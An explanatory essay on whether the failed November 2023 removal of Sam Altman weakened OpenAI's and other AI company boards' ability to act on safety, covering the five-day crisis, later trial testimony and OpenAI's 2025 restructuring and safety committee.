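# Did the failed 2023 removal of Sam Altman weaken AI company boards' ability to act on safety?

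## What happened in November 2023, and was the firing about safety?

OpenAI, the American company that makes ChatGPT, gave a nonprofit board control so that people with no financial stake could overrule its managers and investors. On Friday 17 November 2023, the board dismissed Sam Altman, the company's chief executive and one of its founders. By the following Wednesday he had the job back, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him were leaving the board. Their defeat raised the question of whether directors of AI companies can stop management on safety grounds, and whether they will still try after seeing a board lose. The answer depends partly on what OpenAI's directors were trying to do in 2023, and the people involved still disagree about that.

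### A charity in control of a company

OpenAI began in 2015 as a charity whose mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a program that outperforms people at most intellectual tasks, benefits all of humanity. The work cost far more than donors gave. The Economist's *OpenAI's weird governance structure meant investors had no say* reports that, by OpenAI's own count, only about $130 million of the $1 billion pledged arrived. In 2019 OpenAI created a subsidiary that could take investors' money and described it as a "capped-profit" company. Investors and employees could earn returns up to a cap, which was 100 times the investment for the first backers (OpenAI, 2019). Anything above the cap would go to the charity.

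The charity's directors controlled the subsidiary. Investors and employees signed agreements accepting that the company's duty to its Charter, a short statement of principles, came first, "even at the expense of some or all of their financial stake". Only a minority of directors could hold a stake, and those who did could not vote where investors' interests might conflict with the mission. The directors could also decide when OpenAI had reached AGI, which mattered commercially because Microsoft's licence covered only pre-AGI technology. As the law firm Foley & Lardner (2024) explained, the directors still owed the usual fiduciary duties of nonprofit directors, but the mission took precedence over any obligation to make a profit.

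OpenAI's bylaws from January 2016 let a majority of directors remove any other director by written consent, without warning or a formal meeting. No investor had a board seat, not even Microsoft, which had invested more than $10 billion.

In November 2023 OpenAI's board had six members. Three were founders who worked at the company: Altman, the chairman and president Greg Brockman, and the chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. The other three were independent directors, who neither worked for OpenAI nor held equity in it: Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Three other directors had resigned earlier and nobody had replaced them, so the votes of Sutskever and the three independent directors were enough to remove Altman.

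### Five days

The four voted on Thursday 16 November, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of reporting by the Wall Street Journal's Keach Hagey. Around noon the next day they told Altman on a video call, minutes before the public announcement. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, had heard a few minutes before Altman. The board wrote in its statement (OpenAI, 2023) that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" and that this had hindered its ability to exercise its responsibilities, but it gave no example. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive. The board also removed Brockman as chairman but expected him to stay at the company. He resigned within hours, and several senior researchers followed.

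The directors were then reluctant to explain themselves to the executives. At one meeting, Murati and her colleagues said the whole executive team would quit unless the directors gave their reasons or resigned within thirty minutes. On Saturday the directors agreed in principle to step down and let Altman return, but they let the deadline pass. On Sunday Altman came to the office to negotiate, with Nadella mediating. Murati wanted to rehire Altman, but the board replaced her with Emmett Shear, the former head of the streaming site Twitch, after at least two other candidates had reportedly declined. The board had also approached Anthropic, a rival founded by former OpenAI staff, about a merger, but Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused.

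Microsoft responded by announcing that Altman and Brockman would run a new AI research team there. On Monday 20 November, OpenAI's employees sent the board a letter demanding that every director resign and that Altman and Brockman return. They warned that they might otherwise follow the two men to Microsoft, and wrote that the directors' conduct had shown they were "incapable of overseeing OpenAI" (InformationWeek, *500-plus OpenAI Workers Demand Board Resignations in Letter*). By that night 747 of 770 employees had signed, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023), though other counts give 745. Sutskever signed and publicly apologised for his part in the firing.

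The two sides reached a deal late on Tuesday. Altman returned as chief executive. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, while D'Angelo stayed. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, joined as chair, and the economist Larry Summers also joined. OpenAI gave Microsoft a non-voting observer on the new board and promised an independent review of the events. Altman and Brockman also made concessions. Neither got his board seat back at first, and Altman accepted an investigation into his conduct.

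### How the board lost with its powers intact

The directors kept all their formal power throughout those five days. Shareholders of an ordinary company could have voted them out, but OpenAI's investors had little recourse, as Fortune (2023) observed. Even after Sutskever changed sides, the three independents were a majority of the four remaining directors. But the board lost leverage, the ability to make a decision hold against people whose cooperation the company needs.

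Microsoft had the most influence over OpenAI, which trained and ran all its models in Microsoft's data centres. In a passage that Fortune (2023) quoted during the crisis, Jeremy Kahn argued that OpenAI had in effect given Microsoft control by relying on it for most of its cash and computing, even though no governance document recorded this.

Microsoft's job offer probably hurt the board more than the dependence on computing did. According to the employees' letter, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023) reported it, the directors had told executives that allowing OpenAI to be destroyed would be consistent with its mission. That is a defensible reading of the Charter, since a charity that exists to make AI safe might rather close its laboratory than run it badly. But once Microsoft had offered the staff jobs, closing OpenAI would no longer have stopped the work, because much the same people would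 have built much the same systems at a company where the charity had no say.

Employees also had money at stake. Thrive Capital, a venture capital firm, was about to lead a purchase of their shares at a valuation of about $86 billion. Clark, Holmes and Victor reported in *OpenAI’s $86 Billion Share Sale in Jeopardy Following Altman Firing* that the firing put the sale in doubt. Heeter and Clark reported in *Thrive-Led OpenAI Tender to Continue After Altman Returns* that it was set to go ahead as soon as Altman returned, with investors ready to buy potentially $1 billion or more of stock. It is hard to tell from outside how much this influenced the signatories. Their letter is about competence and the mission, and Toner later said that many of them feared retaliation if they did not back Altman. Investors were also exploring legal action to force the board to reverse its decision. As late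 as Monday night, The Irish Times reported, the directors were prepared to test whether staff would carry out their threat, but by then they had few allies left inside the company.

The directors caused some of this damage themselves by giving Murati, their interim chief executive, no case she could make to the staff. She testified in 2026 that she had pressed them for a fuller justification and had wanted Altman to stay. She said "OpenAI was at catastrophic risk of falling apart" (Khaleej Times, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust*, 2026). Murati had taken a side at the time, and the collapse she feared never happened, but Sutskever shared her judgment. He testified that he signed the letter to try to keep the company from being destroyed.

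The board might have done better if it had prepared its evidence, warned Microsoft and briefed the executives, so the quick collapse is weaker evidence about nonprofit control in general than it seems.

### The directors' account

For six months, the public had little explanation for the firing beyond the phrase "not consistently candid". In May 2024, Toner and McCauley published an article in The Economist. They wrote that senior leaders had privately told the board that Altman was cultivating a culture of lying, and they used the episode to argue for government regulation. In an interview the same month, Toner said Altman had not told the board in advance about the release of ChatGPT, or told it that he owned OpenAI's startup fund. She said he had also given the board "inaccurate information" about the few formal safety processes OpenAI had.

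Two books from 2025 add detail. Hagey's *The Optimist* describes a meeting in late 2022 at which Altman told the directors that a safety board run jointly with Microsoft had approved three contentious additions to GPT-4. Toner asked for the paperwork and found approval for only one. Hagey also reports that Altman told Murati the legal department had said a later model, GPT-4 Turbo, needed no review by the safety board. When Murati checked, the company's top lawyer denied having said so. Karen Hao's *Empire of AI* reports that Sutskever told directors Altman was not the person who should have a finger on the button for AGI. In both accounts the complaints came from senior executives, which makes it hard to dismiss the firing as the project of a few outsiders worried about AI.

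Much of the evidence came from Sutskever. In April 2026 The New Yorker described about 70 pages of messages, documents and photographs that he and others had compiled at the board's request. In those pages, they accused Altman of a consistent pattern of lying, and of misrepresenting facts to executives and directors, particularly about safety.

Several of those involved repeated their accounts under oath in the spring of 2026, when Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI came to trial. Musk, a co-founder who had left the board in 2018, accused Altman and Brockman of betraying the charity's purpose.

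- Toner described "a pattern of behavior" related to Altman's "honesty and candor, his resistance of board oversight", and said there was no single cause, Ortutay and O'Brien (2026), in *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*, reported.
- McCauley testified that the directors "had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us". According to The Mendocino Voice (2026), she tied this to a fear that the board was not exercising meaningful oversight just as the stakes for AI safety were about to rise.
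- Murati said that Altman told one person one thing and the next person the opposite, and was at times deceptive with her.
- Sutskever confirmed that he had written a memo accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of pitting executives against one another.

The reversals by Sutskever and Murati are weak evidence that the complaints about Altman were false. Sutskever testified that he changed sides because he wanted to save the company, and he never testified that the memo was wrong. Murati thought both that Altman had deceived people and that firing him was a mistake.

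### The company's account

OpenAI's management quickly denied a safety motive. Fortune (2023) reported that an internal memo from the first weekend attributed the firing to a "breakdown in communications" and ruled out safety, security and privacy practices as the cause. Shear, whom the board had just appointed, wrote on his first day that the board had not removed Altman over any specific disagreement on safety.

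The most substantial evidence on this side is the WilmerHale review. Taylor and Summers, as a special committee of the new board, hired the law firm in December 2023. Its lawyers interviewed dozens of people, including members of the old board, and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. According to the summary OpenAI published in March 2024, they concluded that the old board had not fired Altman over concerns about "product safety or security", the pace of OpenAI's work, its finances, or its statements to investors, customers or partners. They attributed the firing to a loss of trust between the board and Altman. They found that the board had acted within its "broad discretion", but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". They also criticised the directors for acting hastily, without warning key stakeholders, holding a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to respond.

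According to OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors as investigation into his ouster* (2024), Taylor told reporters that the old directors had acted in good faith and that it was "simply a breakdown in trust". When Toner and McCauley published their article, Taylor and Summers replied in The Economist. They rejected the article's account of events, cited WilmerHale's findings, and wrote that they had found Altman forthcoming in six months of almost daily contact.

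Altman testified that he "was not trying to deceive the board" and spoke of "misunderstandings", according to California Insider's *Altman testifies in OpenAI trial, fires back at accusations of cofounder Musk*. Nadella testified that Musk had never complained to him that Microsoft's investments broke any commitment, which helped Microsoft's defence but does little to explain why four directors lost confidence in Altman.

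A less flattering explanation is that the firing was a fight over board seats. Altman had been trying that autumn to remove Toner from the board after she co-wrote a paper he thought critical of OpenAI. Because the board was split over new appointments, one removal could have settled who controlled it. Foley & Lardner saw no apparent conflict of interest in the directors' decision, unless they had acted mainly to entrench themselves. This explanation fits the timing, but it does not account for the complaints from Murati and Sutskever, since neither had an obvious interest in protecting Toner's seat.

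### What the court decided

The trial put much of this on the record but settled none of it. On 18 May 2026 the jury took two hours to find that Musk had sued after the three-year time limit. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted the advisory verdict and dismissed the claims (Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*). The jurors never reached the merits of the claims, which were for breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment. They could have ruled on those without deciding whether the board was right to dismiss Altman.

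Musk announced that he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals 134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a calendar technicality* (2026). No ruling had been reported by early December 2026. The appeal looks unlikely to succeed. Gonzalez Rogers said substantial evidence supported the jury's finding, and the law professor Shubha Ghosh said in Syracuse University College of Law's *He Took Too Long* that such findings can be appealed only in very rare circumstances.

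### Is being misled about safety a safety reason?

The two accounts conflict less than either side suggests. WilmerHale ruled out concerns about a product or the pace of development as the reason for the firing. Toner and McCauley claim that they could not believe what Altman told them, including about safety procedures, rather than that they fired him to stop a particular model. WilmerHale also judged the board's original statement to be an accurate account of its reasons. In that statement, the directors complained that Altman's lack of candour kept them from doing their job, which was to hold the company to a mission of safe and beneficial AI.

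At the trial, Musk's lawyer asked David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, to assume that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and had falsely told others that none was required. Schizer answered that a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe. He was a paid witness for Musk's side and was reasoning from facts that nobody had proved, but the principle seems right. Part-time directors cannot test a model themselves, so they cannot oversee safety unless they can rely on what management tells them.

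But if any dishonesty at a company with a safety mission counts as a safety problem, the label means little. Several of the complaints, such as those about the startup fund or about setting executives against each other, would also have troubled the board of a company with no safety mission. It would help to know whether the four directors would have acted if Altman had been scrupulous about safety reviews and misleading only about money and personnel. Toner's comment that there was "no one single cause" suggests that even the directors may not be able to say.

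I think the evidence best supports the view that the directors fired Altman because they had stopped trusting him, and that safety was one important subject on which they thought he had misled them. No one has produced evidence that they were trying to halt a dangerous system. This limits what their defeat can show about boards and safety, because they never asked staff, investors or Microsoft to accept a costly decision for a stated safety reason.

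The WilmerHale review could have reduced the remaining doubt, but OpenAI published only a summary of a few paragraphs. The New Yorker found that no written report had ever come out, which surprised many employees and executives. Altman recalled that the new directors had received the details orally, but a person involved disputed that. The two directors who oversaw the review had joined the board under the deal that brought Altman back. That is a reason to want the evidence, though it doesn't make the findings wrong. The summary doesn't mention the three GPT-4 additions or GPT-4 Turbo. WilmerHale's lawyers may have examined those allegations and found them false, or found them true but not serious enough to require dismissal, and the conclusion that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal" is consistent with both.

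## Did the defeat make directors less willing or less able to act?

OpenAI's directors lost in 2023 with the rules on their side, and directors at other AI companies could see how. People who worry about a chilling effect infer that boards will now hesitate to use powers they still hold. The argument runs together three claims that need different evidence:

- Deterrence: directors expect that if they confront management they will lose, and lose their seats as well.
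- Selection: companies now choose directors who are less likely to confront management in the first place.
- Leverage: staff, investors and partners have learned that they can reverse a board's decision.

Only deterrence is strictly about willingness. A board full of brave people would still be weak if the staff could overturn whatever it decided.

### Deterrence

Deterrence is hard to observe because a director who decides against a fight usually leaves no trace. Good evidence would be a survey of directors, or an interview in which one admitted dropping a safety concern for fear of how staff would react. The legal scholarship on the episode mostly reasons from incentives instead. Weiss (2026), in *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups*, examines the theory behind mission-led control and warns that OpenAI and Anthropic are too small a sample to generalise from. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate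 Governance* (2025), an unsigned chapter in the Harvard Law Review, says it "can only speculate" about why the board misjudged its position.

Some OpenAI board members told The New Yorker in 2026 that doubts about the WilmerHale review could create "a need for another investigation", according to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who quotes the article in *OpenAI #16*. Thoroughly intimidated directors would probably not say that to a reporter, though suggesting an investigation is much easier than ordering one.

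Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, count only three companies that have let self-appointed people override investors for the sake of a mission sharply at odds with profit: Ben & Jerry's, OpenAI and Anthropic. In July 2021 the independent directors of Ben & Jerry's announced that the company would stop licensing its ice cream in Israel. In 2022 its parent company, Unilever, gave the Israeli licensee permanent rights to sell there. That defeat was as complete as the one at OpenAI, yet the directors sued Unilever again in 2024. Their resistance inside the company ended only when a new owner imposed a retroactive term limit that disqualified the chair and two others, and the remaining independent directors resigned rather than sign its code of conduct. They are challenging the new rules in court. One case proves little, but it suggests that replacing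 directors is a more effective way for owners to stop a board's resistance than intimidating them.

### Selection

Altman's supporters had some say over who joined the board after the failed removal. In their letter, employees asked for two new lead independent directors and named Bret Taylor and Will Hurd (Fan and Nguyen, 2025, *Novel Corporate Governance Structures*). Taylor was chair within two days. Musk alleged in a 2024 complaint that Altman had "hand-picked" the new directors and Microsoft had "blessed" them, but only "on information and belief", a phrase lawyers use when a client does not claim first-hand knowledge.

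Commentators mostly agreed about what kind of directors joined OpenAI's board after the failed removal. Advisor Perspectives' *OpenAI Exposes the Clash of Governing Money and Mission* (2023) described them as establishment figures who made the board look like those of other companies. Caputo (2024), in *What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation*, wrote that the new directors "seem less worried about catastrophic harms".

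All of this infers directors' behaviour from their careers. A former Treasury secretary is not obviously more timid than a think-tank researcher, and may find it easier to stand up to Microsoft. The 2023 board was also an unusual baseline. Platformer's *OpenAI's alignment problem* notes that OpenAI had always mixed corporate and public-benefit directors, and that the mix had tilted away from business after the LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman left in March 2023, so some of the change restored an older balance. Confirming that the new directors were selected for being less willing to act would take evidence that the people choosing them had passed over candidates who might confront Altman, or that the new directors had allowed something their predecessors would have stopped.

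Companies can also get the same result by changing the structure without changing the directors. In December 2024 OpenAI proposed making the charity a large shareholder without control. Fried and Reiter say the aim was apparently to reduce the directors' power, although pressure from the investor SoftBank to abolish the profit cap also played a part. The attorneys general of California and Delaware insisted that the charity keep control. Fried and Reiter predict that few companies will create such boards after what happened at Ben & Jerry's and OpenAI.

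Caputo points to a more practical weakness. As of October 2024, OpenAI's management appointed the internal group that reviewed evidence of dangerous capabilities and decided which cases to send up to the board. The directors therefore relied on people the chief executive controlled for the reports they needed to check the chief executive's decisions. Even directors willing to act would struggle with that, and the 2023 board had complained of much the same problem.

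### Leverage

Leverage has the best evidence, because everyone watched it work. Governance scholars have mostly tried to explain why it beat formal control so easily.

Fan and Nguyen compare OpenAI with an ordinary startup, where venture capital firms buy shares on condition that they get board seats, which they use to help hire and fire management. Those firms and the founders settle their conflicts in private, and all of them own stock. OpenAI's investors had no seats, so they and the directors could not settle a dispute between money and mission inside the boardroom. Fan and Nguyen trace "board friction, a management coup, and superalignment defection" to this double structure (superalignment was OpenAI's team for controlling AI more capable than people). They also ask whether companies that write public goals into their constitutions neglect ordinary good governance.

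*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* argues that OpenAI denied shareholders control but left itself open to pressure from others who wanted profit. The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales coined "amoral drift" for the way public companies shed social commitments under pressure from the stock market. In their model, a shareholder who dislikes pollution still sells to a bidder who will pollute, because one small vote won't change the outcome. OpenAI paid its employees in equity and gave Microsoft a large share of future profits. The chapter calls such people and firms "superstakeholders", who want profit as much as shareholders do and can also cripple the company by withdrawing their labour or computing power. OpenAI's valuation rose from $29 billion to $80 billion in about a year, so its engineers had a lot of money at stake. They could also threaten to quit at little risk, because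 they could easily find work elsewhere.

The chapter suggests paying staff more shares when the company meets safety goals. It also notes that a grant paying out after three years will not restrain someone whose work might cause harm in twenty years.

Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School argues that a company's constitution binds the company but not its talent, which can be "acquired and redeployed free from these constraints". Matteo Gatti, reviewing Tallarita's article for Jotwell, explains that by hiring Altman and his colleagues, Microsoft would in effect have bought OpenAI without paying its shareholders. Tallarita doubts that a more tightly drafted constitution would help, because a company that made profit truly impossible would lose capital to companies that stayed vague about it.

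Weiss uses a small model to show why even a perfectly public-spirited director, who is neither weak nor insincere, might give in. Suppose a company can add a safety feature that raises its product's net value to society by 10 but makes it less profitable. An investor threatens to shut the company down unless it releases the product at once. If the company closes, the value is zero.

| Value without / with the feature | Director's choice, free of pressure | Director's choice, under threat | Loss to society |
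|---|---|---|---|
| −15 / −5 | No release (0) | No release (0) | 0 |
| −5 / 5 | Release with feature (5) | Let the company close (0) | 5 |
| 5 / 15 | Release with feature (15) | Release without feature (5) | 10 |

The investor's pressure works only when the product does some good even without the feature, which is also when the pressure harms society most. OpenAI's directors were in a worse position than the director in this model, because Microsoft's job offer meant that the payoff from closing the company was not zero. If a rival will build the harmful product anyway, a director who lets the company close in the middle case gets a payoff of −5 rather than 0, and the threat to close is no longer useful.

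None of this establishes that staff and investors have gained leverage over boards since 2023. Better evidence would be a later dispute in which they threatened to leave early on and the board backed down. Staff also don't always use their leverage to push for speed. Mowshowitz relays The New Yorker's account of an old plan at OpenAI to have governments bid against one another for its technology, which executives abandoned after several employees talked about quitting. Similar support could help a board that wanted to slow down. But Caputo reports that almost half of OpenAI's AI safety researchers left after the old board fell. They were the employees most likely to side with directors in a dispute about safety, and their departure is the best reason to think that OpenAI's board had less leverage afterwards than before.

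### Could a better prepared board have won?

Many observers blame the directors' tactics rather than their position. *OpenAI: The future is looking great for AI, less so for humanity*, published by the Swiss business school IMD, calls the firing "a howler of an own goal". There are good reasons for this view. The chief scientist and the chief technology officer, the two executives best placed to hold the staff together, had complained to the directors about Altman, but by Monday both had signed the letter against the board. The directors published none of their evidence, gave Microsoft almost no warning, had no successor who wanted the job on their terms, and acted while employees were waiting to sell their shares.

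The events of 2023 don't show that a more careful board would have lost. Such a board could have put Altman on leave and hired outside investigators. It could also have waited for the share sale to close, settled terms with Murati, and given Nadella and the staff a documented account on the first morning.

Some of this preparation was riskier than it looks in hindsight. Mowshowitz writes that Sutskever sent his evidence in disappearing messages because he was afraid of Altman, and each additional person who knew the secret might have told Altman. Altman was already trying to remove Toner and had an ally on the board in Brockman. After the firing, he ran what he called a "government-in-exile" from his house and, by his own account, spent more than twelve hours a day on calls. With a week's warning, he could have started this effort before the vote.

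The evidence was also hard to present to more than 700 employees over a weekend. Mowshowitz, who has no doubt that Altman misled people, accepts that none of the alleged lies was conclusive on its own and that the case lay in the pattern.

Better preparation by the board would not have removed other pressures. Microsoft would still have owned the data centres, and employees would still have held equity whose value seemed to depend on Altman. Vinod Khosla, whose venture firm had invested in OpenAI, posted that weekend that the firm wanted Altman back but would fund whatever he did next. Weiss observes that a valuable founder's threat to leave can endanger a startup as much as an investor's threat to withhold money.

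How much these pressures matter depends on what the board is asking people to accept. Replacing a dishonest chief executive need not cost the staff much if a credible successor keeps the business running. OpenAI's directors were in a dispute of this kind, and good preparation might well have won it for them. Holding back a profitable model would cost staff and investors money even if they fully believed the board's explanation. Poor execution probably explains most of why the directors lost so quickly in 2023, but a well-prepared board could still lose a dispute over holding back a model.

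### The case against mission-minded directors

Some investors thought the directors themselves had been the danger. Khosla argued this most fully in *OpenAI’s Board Set Back the Promise of Artificial Intelligence*, writing that "the wrong boards can damage companies" and that fancy titles, such as Toner's at Georgetown, can give people a false sense that they understand how entrepreneurs innovate. Khosla thought the directors' "religion" of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, could have delayed enormous benefits. The summary on Khosla Ventures' site describes a future with free doctors for everyone and nearly free tutors for every child.

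Writers who want AI developed quickly were ruder. Infonomena's *Disaster Altruism and the Weekend Revolution at OpenAI* lists "detachment from reality, grandiosity, catastrophism" among the common traits of people who worry about AI safety.

The insults do contain a serious point: delay has downsides, and a board worried about catastrophe may underestimate them. But this doesn't explain the firing well. Toner and McCauley had worked in effective altruism, but Fortune (2023) found it unclear whether Sutskever belonged to the movement, and the complaints that came out later were mostly about honesty. Khosla also had money at stake in OpenAI, which had told investors to view their investment "in the spirit of a donation".

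Fried and Reiter give the more careful version. Most critics expect mission-minded directors to do too little, by yielding to commercial pressure. Fried and Reiter think they may also do too much, because nobody can replace them and nothing rewards them for serving the mission well. At OpenAI, they argue, the directors nearly wiped out the investors and then got the opposite of what they wanted: Altman stayed, while Sutskever, Murati and other safety-minded staff eventually left to start competing companies. They doubt that directors who answered to people with money at risk would have tried it. (Fried discloses having given expert evidence in a private arbitration related to one of the conflicts that the paper covers.)

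They are probably right about that, but directors who answered to investors might equally have kept a chief executive who was hiding something dangerous, and OpenAI had kept investors off its board to avoid that risk. The departures are also uncertain evidence. Lostri, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2023) recall in *The Chaos at OpenAI is a Death Knell for AI Self-Regulation* that Dario Amodei and ten colleagues had left OpenAI to found Anthropic in 2020, without a boardroom crisis.

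### What it cost the people who agreed with the board

The firing also started an argument among effective altruists and rationalists, overlapping communities with a long-standing interest in AI risk. They were already in trouble because FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange founded by the prominent effective altruist Sam Bankman-Fried, had collapsed a year earlier. Fortune linked the two episodes within days, though it acknowledged that OpenAI's was more complicated. IMD predicted that anyone in Silicon Valley with serious concerns about AI safety would now struggle to be taken seriously.

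Mowshowitz sides firmly with the old board about Altman. He calls the "Battle of the Board" the central event in OpenAI's history and the later inquiry "mostly fake", though he finds Altman's account of the break with Musk more accurate than Musk's. But a reader could share his view of Altman and still think the attempted removal was a mistake. Effective altruists generally judge actions by their expected results, and by that standard the directors had to weigh their chance of losing and what a loss would do to everyone who shared their concerns. The board's defenders can reply that directors who had read Sutskever's evidence and done nothing would have failed at the one job the charity gave them.

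Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who has funded AI safety work, said the crisis showed how fragile voluntary governance is. The concession is notable because he had invested in Anthropic, which has a voluntary governance scheme.

Lostri and colleagues expected talent, and perhaps venture funding, to move away from companies with cautious boards. Investors, at least, did not abandon Anthropic, which gives outside trustees power over its board and filed to go public in June 2026, as Fortune (2026) reported. The comparison is imperfect because a large enough majority of Anthropic's shareholders can dismiss the trustees. The old board's concerns also kept some influence at OpenAI. Since October 2025, the charter of OpenAI's business has required its directors to consider only the mission, not shareholders' returns, on safety and security questions. According to Fried and Reiter, the two attorneys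 general apparently insisted on this requirement.

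## What can the boards of OpenAI and Anthropic do now, and have they done it?

OpenAI's nonprofit board has grown from three directors to eleven since Altman's return. The attorneys general of California and Delaware have reshaped its powers, which are narrower than in 2023 but more explicit about safety. Directors have formally asked at least twice for a model to be delayed, but there is no public sign that they have overruled management when it objected.

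### OpenAI's directors since 2023

The board that took over in November 2023 consisted of Taylor, Summers and D'Angelo. When the WilmerHale review ended in March 2024, Altman rejoined along with three new directors: Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a former head of the Gates Foundation; Nicole Seligman, a former Sony executive; and Fidji Simo, who then ran the delivery company Instacart. Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had led the National Security Agency, and Zico Kolter, a machine-learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University, joined later that year. The infrastructure investor Adebayo Ogunlesi joined in January 2025. Simo left the board in 2025 to become an OpenAI executive, and Summers resigned that November.

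In July 2026 OpenAI added two banking chief executives, David Vélez and Robin Vince, to its board. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, joined in September 2026 as the eleventh director. Of the new directors, he is by far the most similar to those who lost in 2023.

### The plan to end nonprofit control

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed turning its business into a public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' interests against a stated public benefit. The PBC would run the whole business, and the charity would hire staff to pursue projects in health care, education and science.

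In April 2025, twelve former employees filed a brief in Musk's lawsuit arguing that the charity's control was essential to OpenAI's mission and that the company had used it to recruit people. The same month, nonprofit-law scholars, former employees and other critics sent the two attorneys general an open letter titled "Not For Private Gain". One of the group's main concerns was who could hold the company to its mission. Attorneys general supervise charities on the public's behalf, but if an ordinary public benefit corporation disregards its mission, only shareholders have recourse, as the group's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) explains.

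OpenAI announced on 5 May 2025 that the charity would keep control after all. It still rejected the legal case against it. In a letter to California's attorney general ten days later, OpenAI (2025) wrote that many of its opponents' arguments "collapse under a fair account of the facts". The conversion went through that October, and the charity became the OpenAI Foundation. Not For Private Gain compared the result with what came before:

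| | Structure from 2019 | December 2024 plan | October 2025 outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the mission outrank profit? | Yes | No | Only on safety and security |
| What does the charity control? | Management of the business | Nothing beyond a minority shareholder's rights | Appointment of directors, and approval of safety and security decisions |
| Does the charity govern AGI? | Yes | No | No |
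| What does the charity own? | About 2%, plus all profits above the cap | Reportedly about $30 billion in shares | 26%, then worth about $130 billion, plus a warrant |

Microsoft's licence used to exclude AGI, which left OpenAI's directors free to keep such a system off the market if they thought that best for humanity. The new terms ended that exclusion, so the directors lost that control.

### What the agreements let directors do

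The conditions are in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with OpenAI, which is under a San Francisco court's jurisdiction. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists very similar conditions.

Only the Foundation's board can appoint the PBC's directors. It can also remove them, but shareholders can remove up to a third of the board in any twelve months by a two-thirds vote. The Foundation owns 26% of the company. If votes are proportional to shares, holders of about nine-tenths of the remaining shares would have to vote together to remove a director the Foundation wanted to keep.

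The strongest safety power belongs to the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) of the Foundation's board, which Kolter chairs. When OpenAI created it in May 2024, it could only make recommendations to the full board, and Altman was a member. Peters reported in *OpenAI is launching an ‘independent’ safety board* that OpenAI made the committee independent that September and let it delay launches. Altman left the committee. Under the California memorandum, the SSC can halt a release even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow it, and OpenAI must warn the attorney general before materially changing the committee's authority.

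It is less clear whether the SSC can stop training. The memorandum mentions halting releases. It also mentions oversight of "model development and deployment" and a right to approve the PBC's actions on safety and security, which might well cover a training run. But OpenAI has published neither the 2024 board resolution that defines the committee's authority nor the contract behind the approval right. The power to stop training matters because a model can do damage before its release, as OpenAI found in July 2026.

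The OpenAI directors with the fewest commercial ties now have a harder time dismissing a chief executive. In 2023, four members of a single board could do it. The business is now a PBC with its own board, which would normally make that decision, and neither Kolter nor Christiano has a vote there. They could force a dismissal only by persuading the rest of the Foundation's board to replace the PBC's directors.

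OpenAI's PBC directors must consider only the mission when they decide "safety and security issues", but Not For Private Gain (2026) notes that OpenAI has never publicly explained how it interprets that phrase. If directors again concluded that a chief executive had misled them about safety reviews, they might first have to argue about whether dismissing him was a safety issue and so fell under this rule.

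### The same people on both boards

Kolter and Christiano sit only on the Foundation's board, and the other nine directors sit on both. The Foundation's power to dismiss the PBC's directors is therefore largely held by those same directors. The memorandum required only two directors who sit solely on the Foundation's board within a year, including the SSC's chair. It also requires directors who sit on both boards to take annual training in their separate duties, partly from the PBC's chief compliance officer.

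The Foundation has a large financial interest in the PBC. Its stake was worth close to $200 billion by September 2026, according to Not For Private Gain, and its warrant gives it more shares if the PBC's share price rises at least tenfold within fifteen years. The group worries that this rewards speed and could bias the SSC's decisions about releases. Even a director who owns no shares may want the share price to rise, because the money would pay for the Foundation's charitable work.

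In *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), Ellen Aprill, a specialist in nonprofit tax law, says the settlement protects the mission better than earlier proposals that would have left the charity mostly giving out grants. But she said of directors who serve on both boards that "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". She added that outsiders can't easily judge how well a company is governed when it has to publish so little.

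Critics were harsher in their October 2026 *OpenAI Report Card*, which concludes that OpenAI met the minimum requirements for nonprofit control "but not the intent". It lists directors' outside interests: D'Angelo holds equity in Cerebras, which has a $20 billion contract with OpenAI, and Taylor runs Sierra, an OpenAI partner. These ties don't show that either man has put money ahead of safety, but the old board's independent directors were chosen partly to avoid such questions.

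Some of the report card's other charges are shakier. It lists the Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, among four safety groups that OpenAI dissolved. The Financial Times had reported that the team disbanded in July, but OpenAI says it still exists (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). The report card also accuses OpenAI of removing safety from its mission, but Not For Private Gain, which is also critical of OpenAI, rates the company as compliant on keeping its mission unchanged.

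The one advantage of overlapping boards is that directors who answer for both money and mission can settle conflicts between the two in private, which the 2023 board could not do, and with better knowledge of the business. The risk is that they will favour the business and nobody outside will know.

Management also makes the first decision on whether to release a model. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for judging whether a model is safe enough, an internal Safety Advisory Group assesses the risks and recommends safeguards. The chief executive or someone he designates then decides. The board's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) can intervene, but it depends on management for much of its information.

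### Has the committee used its powers?

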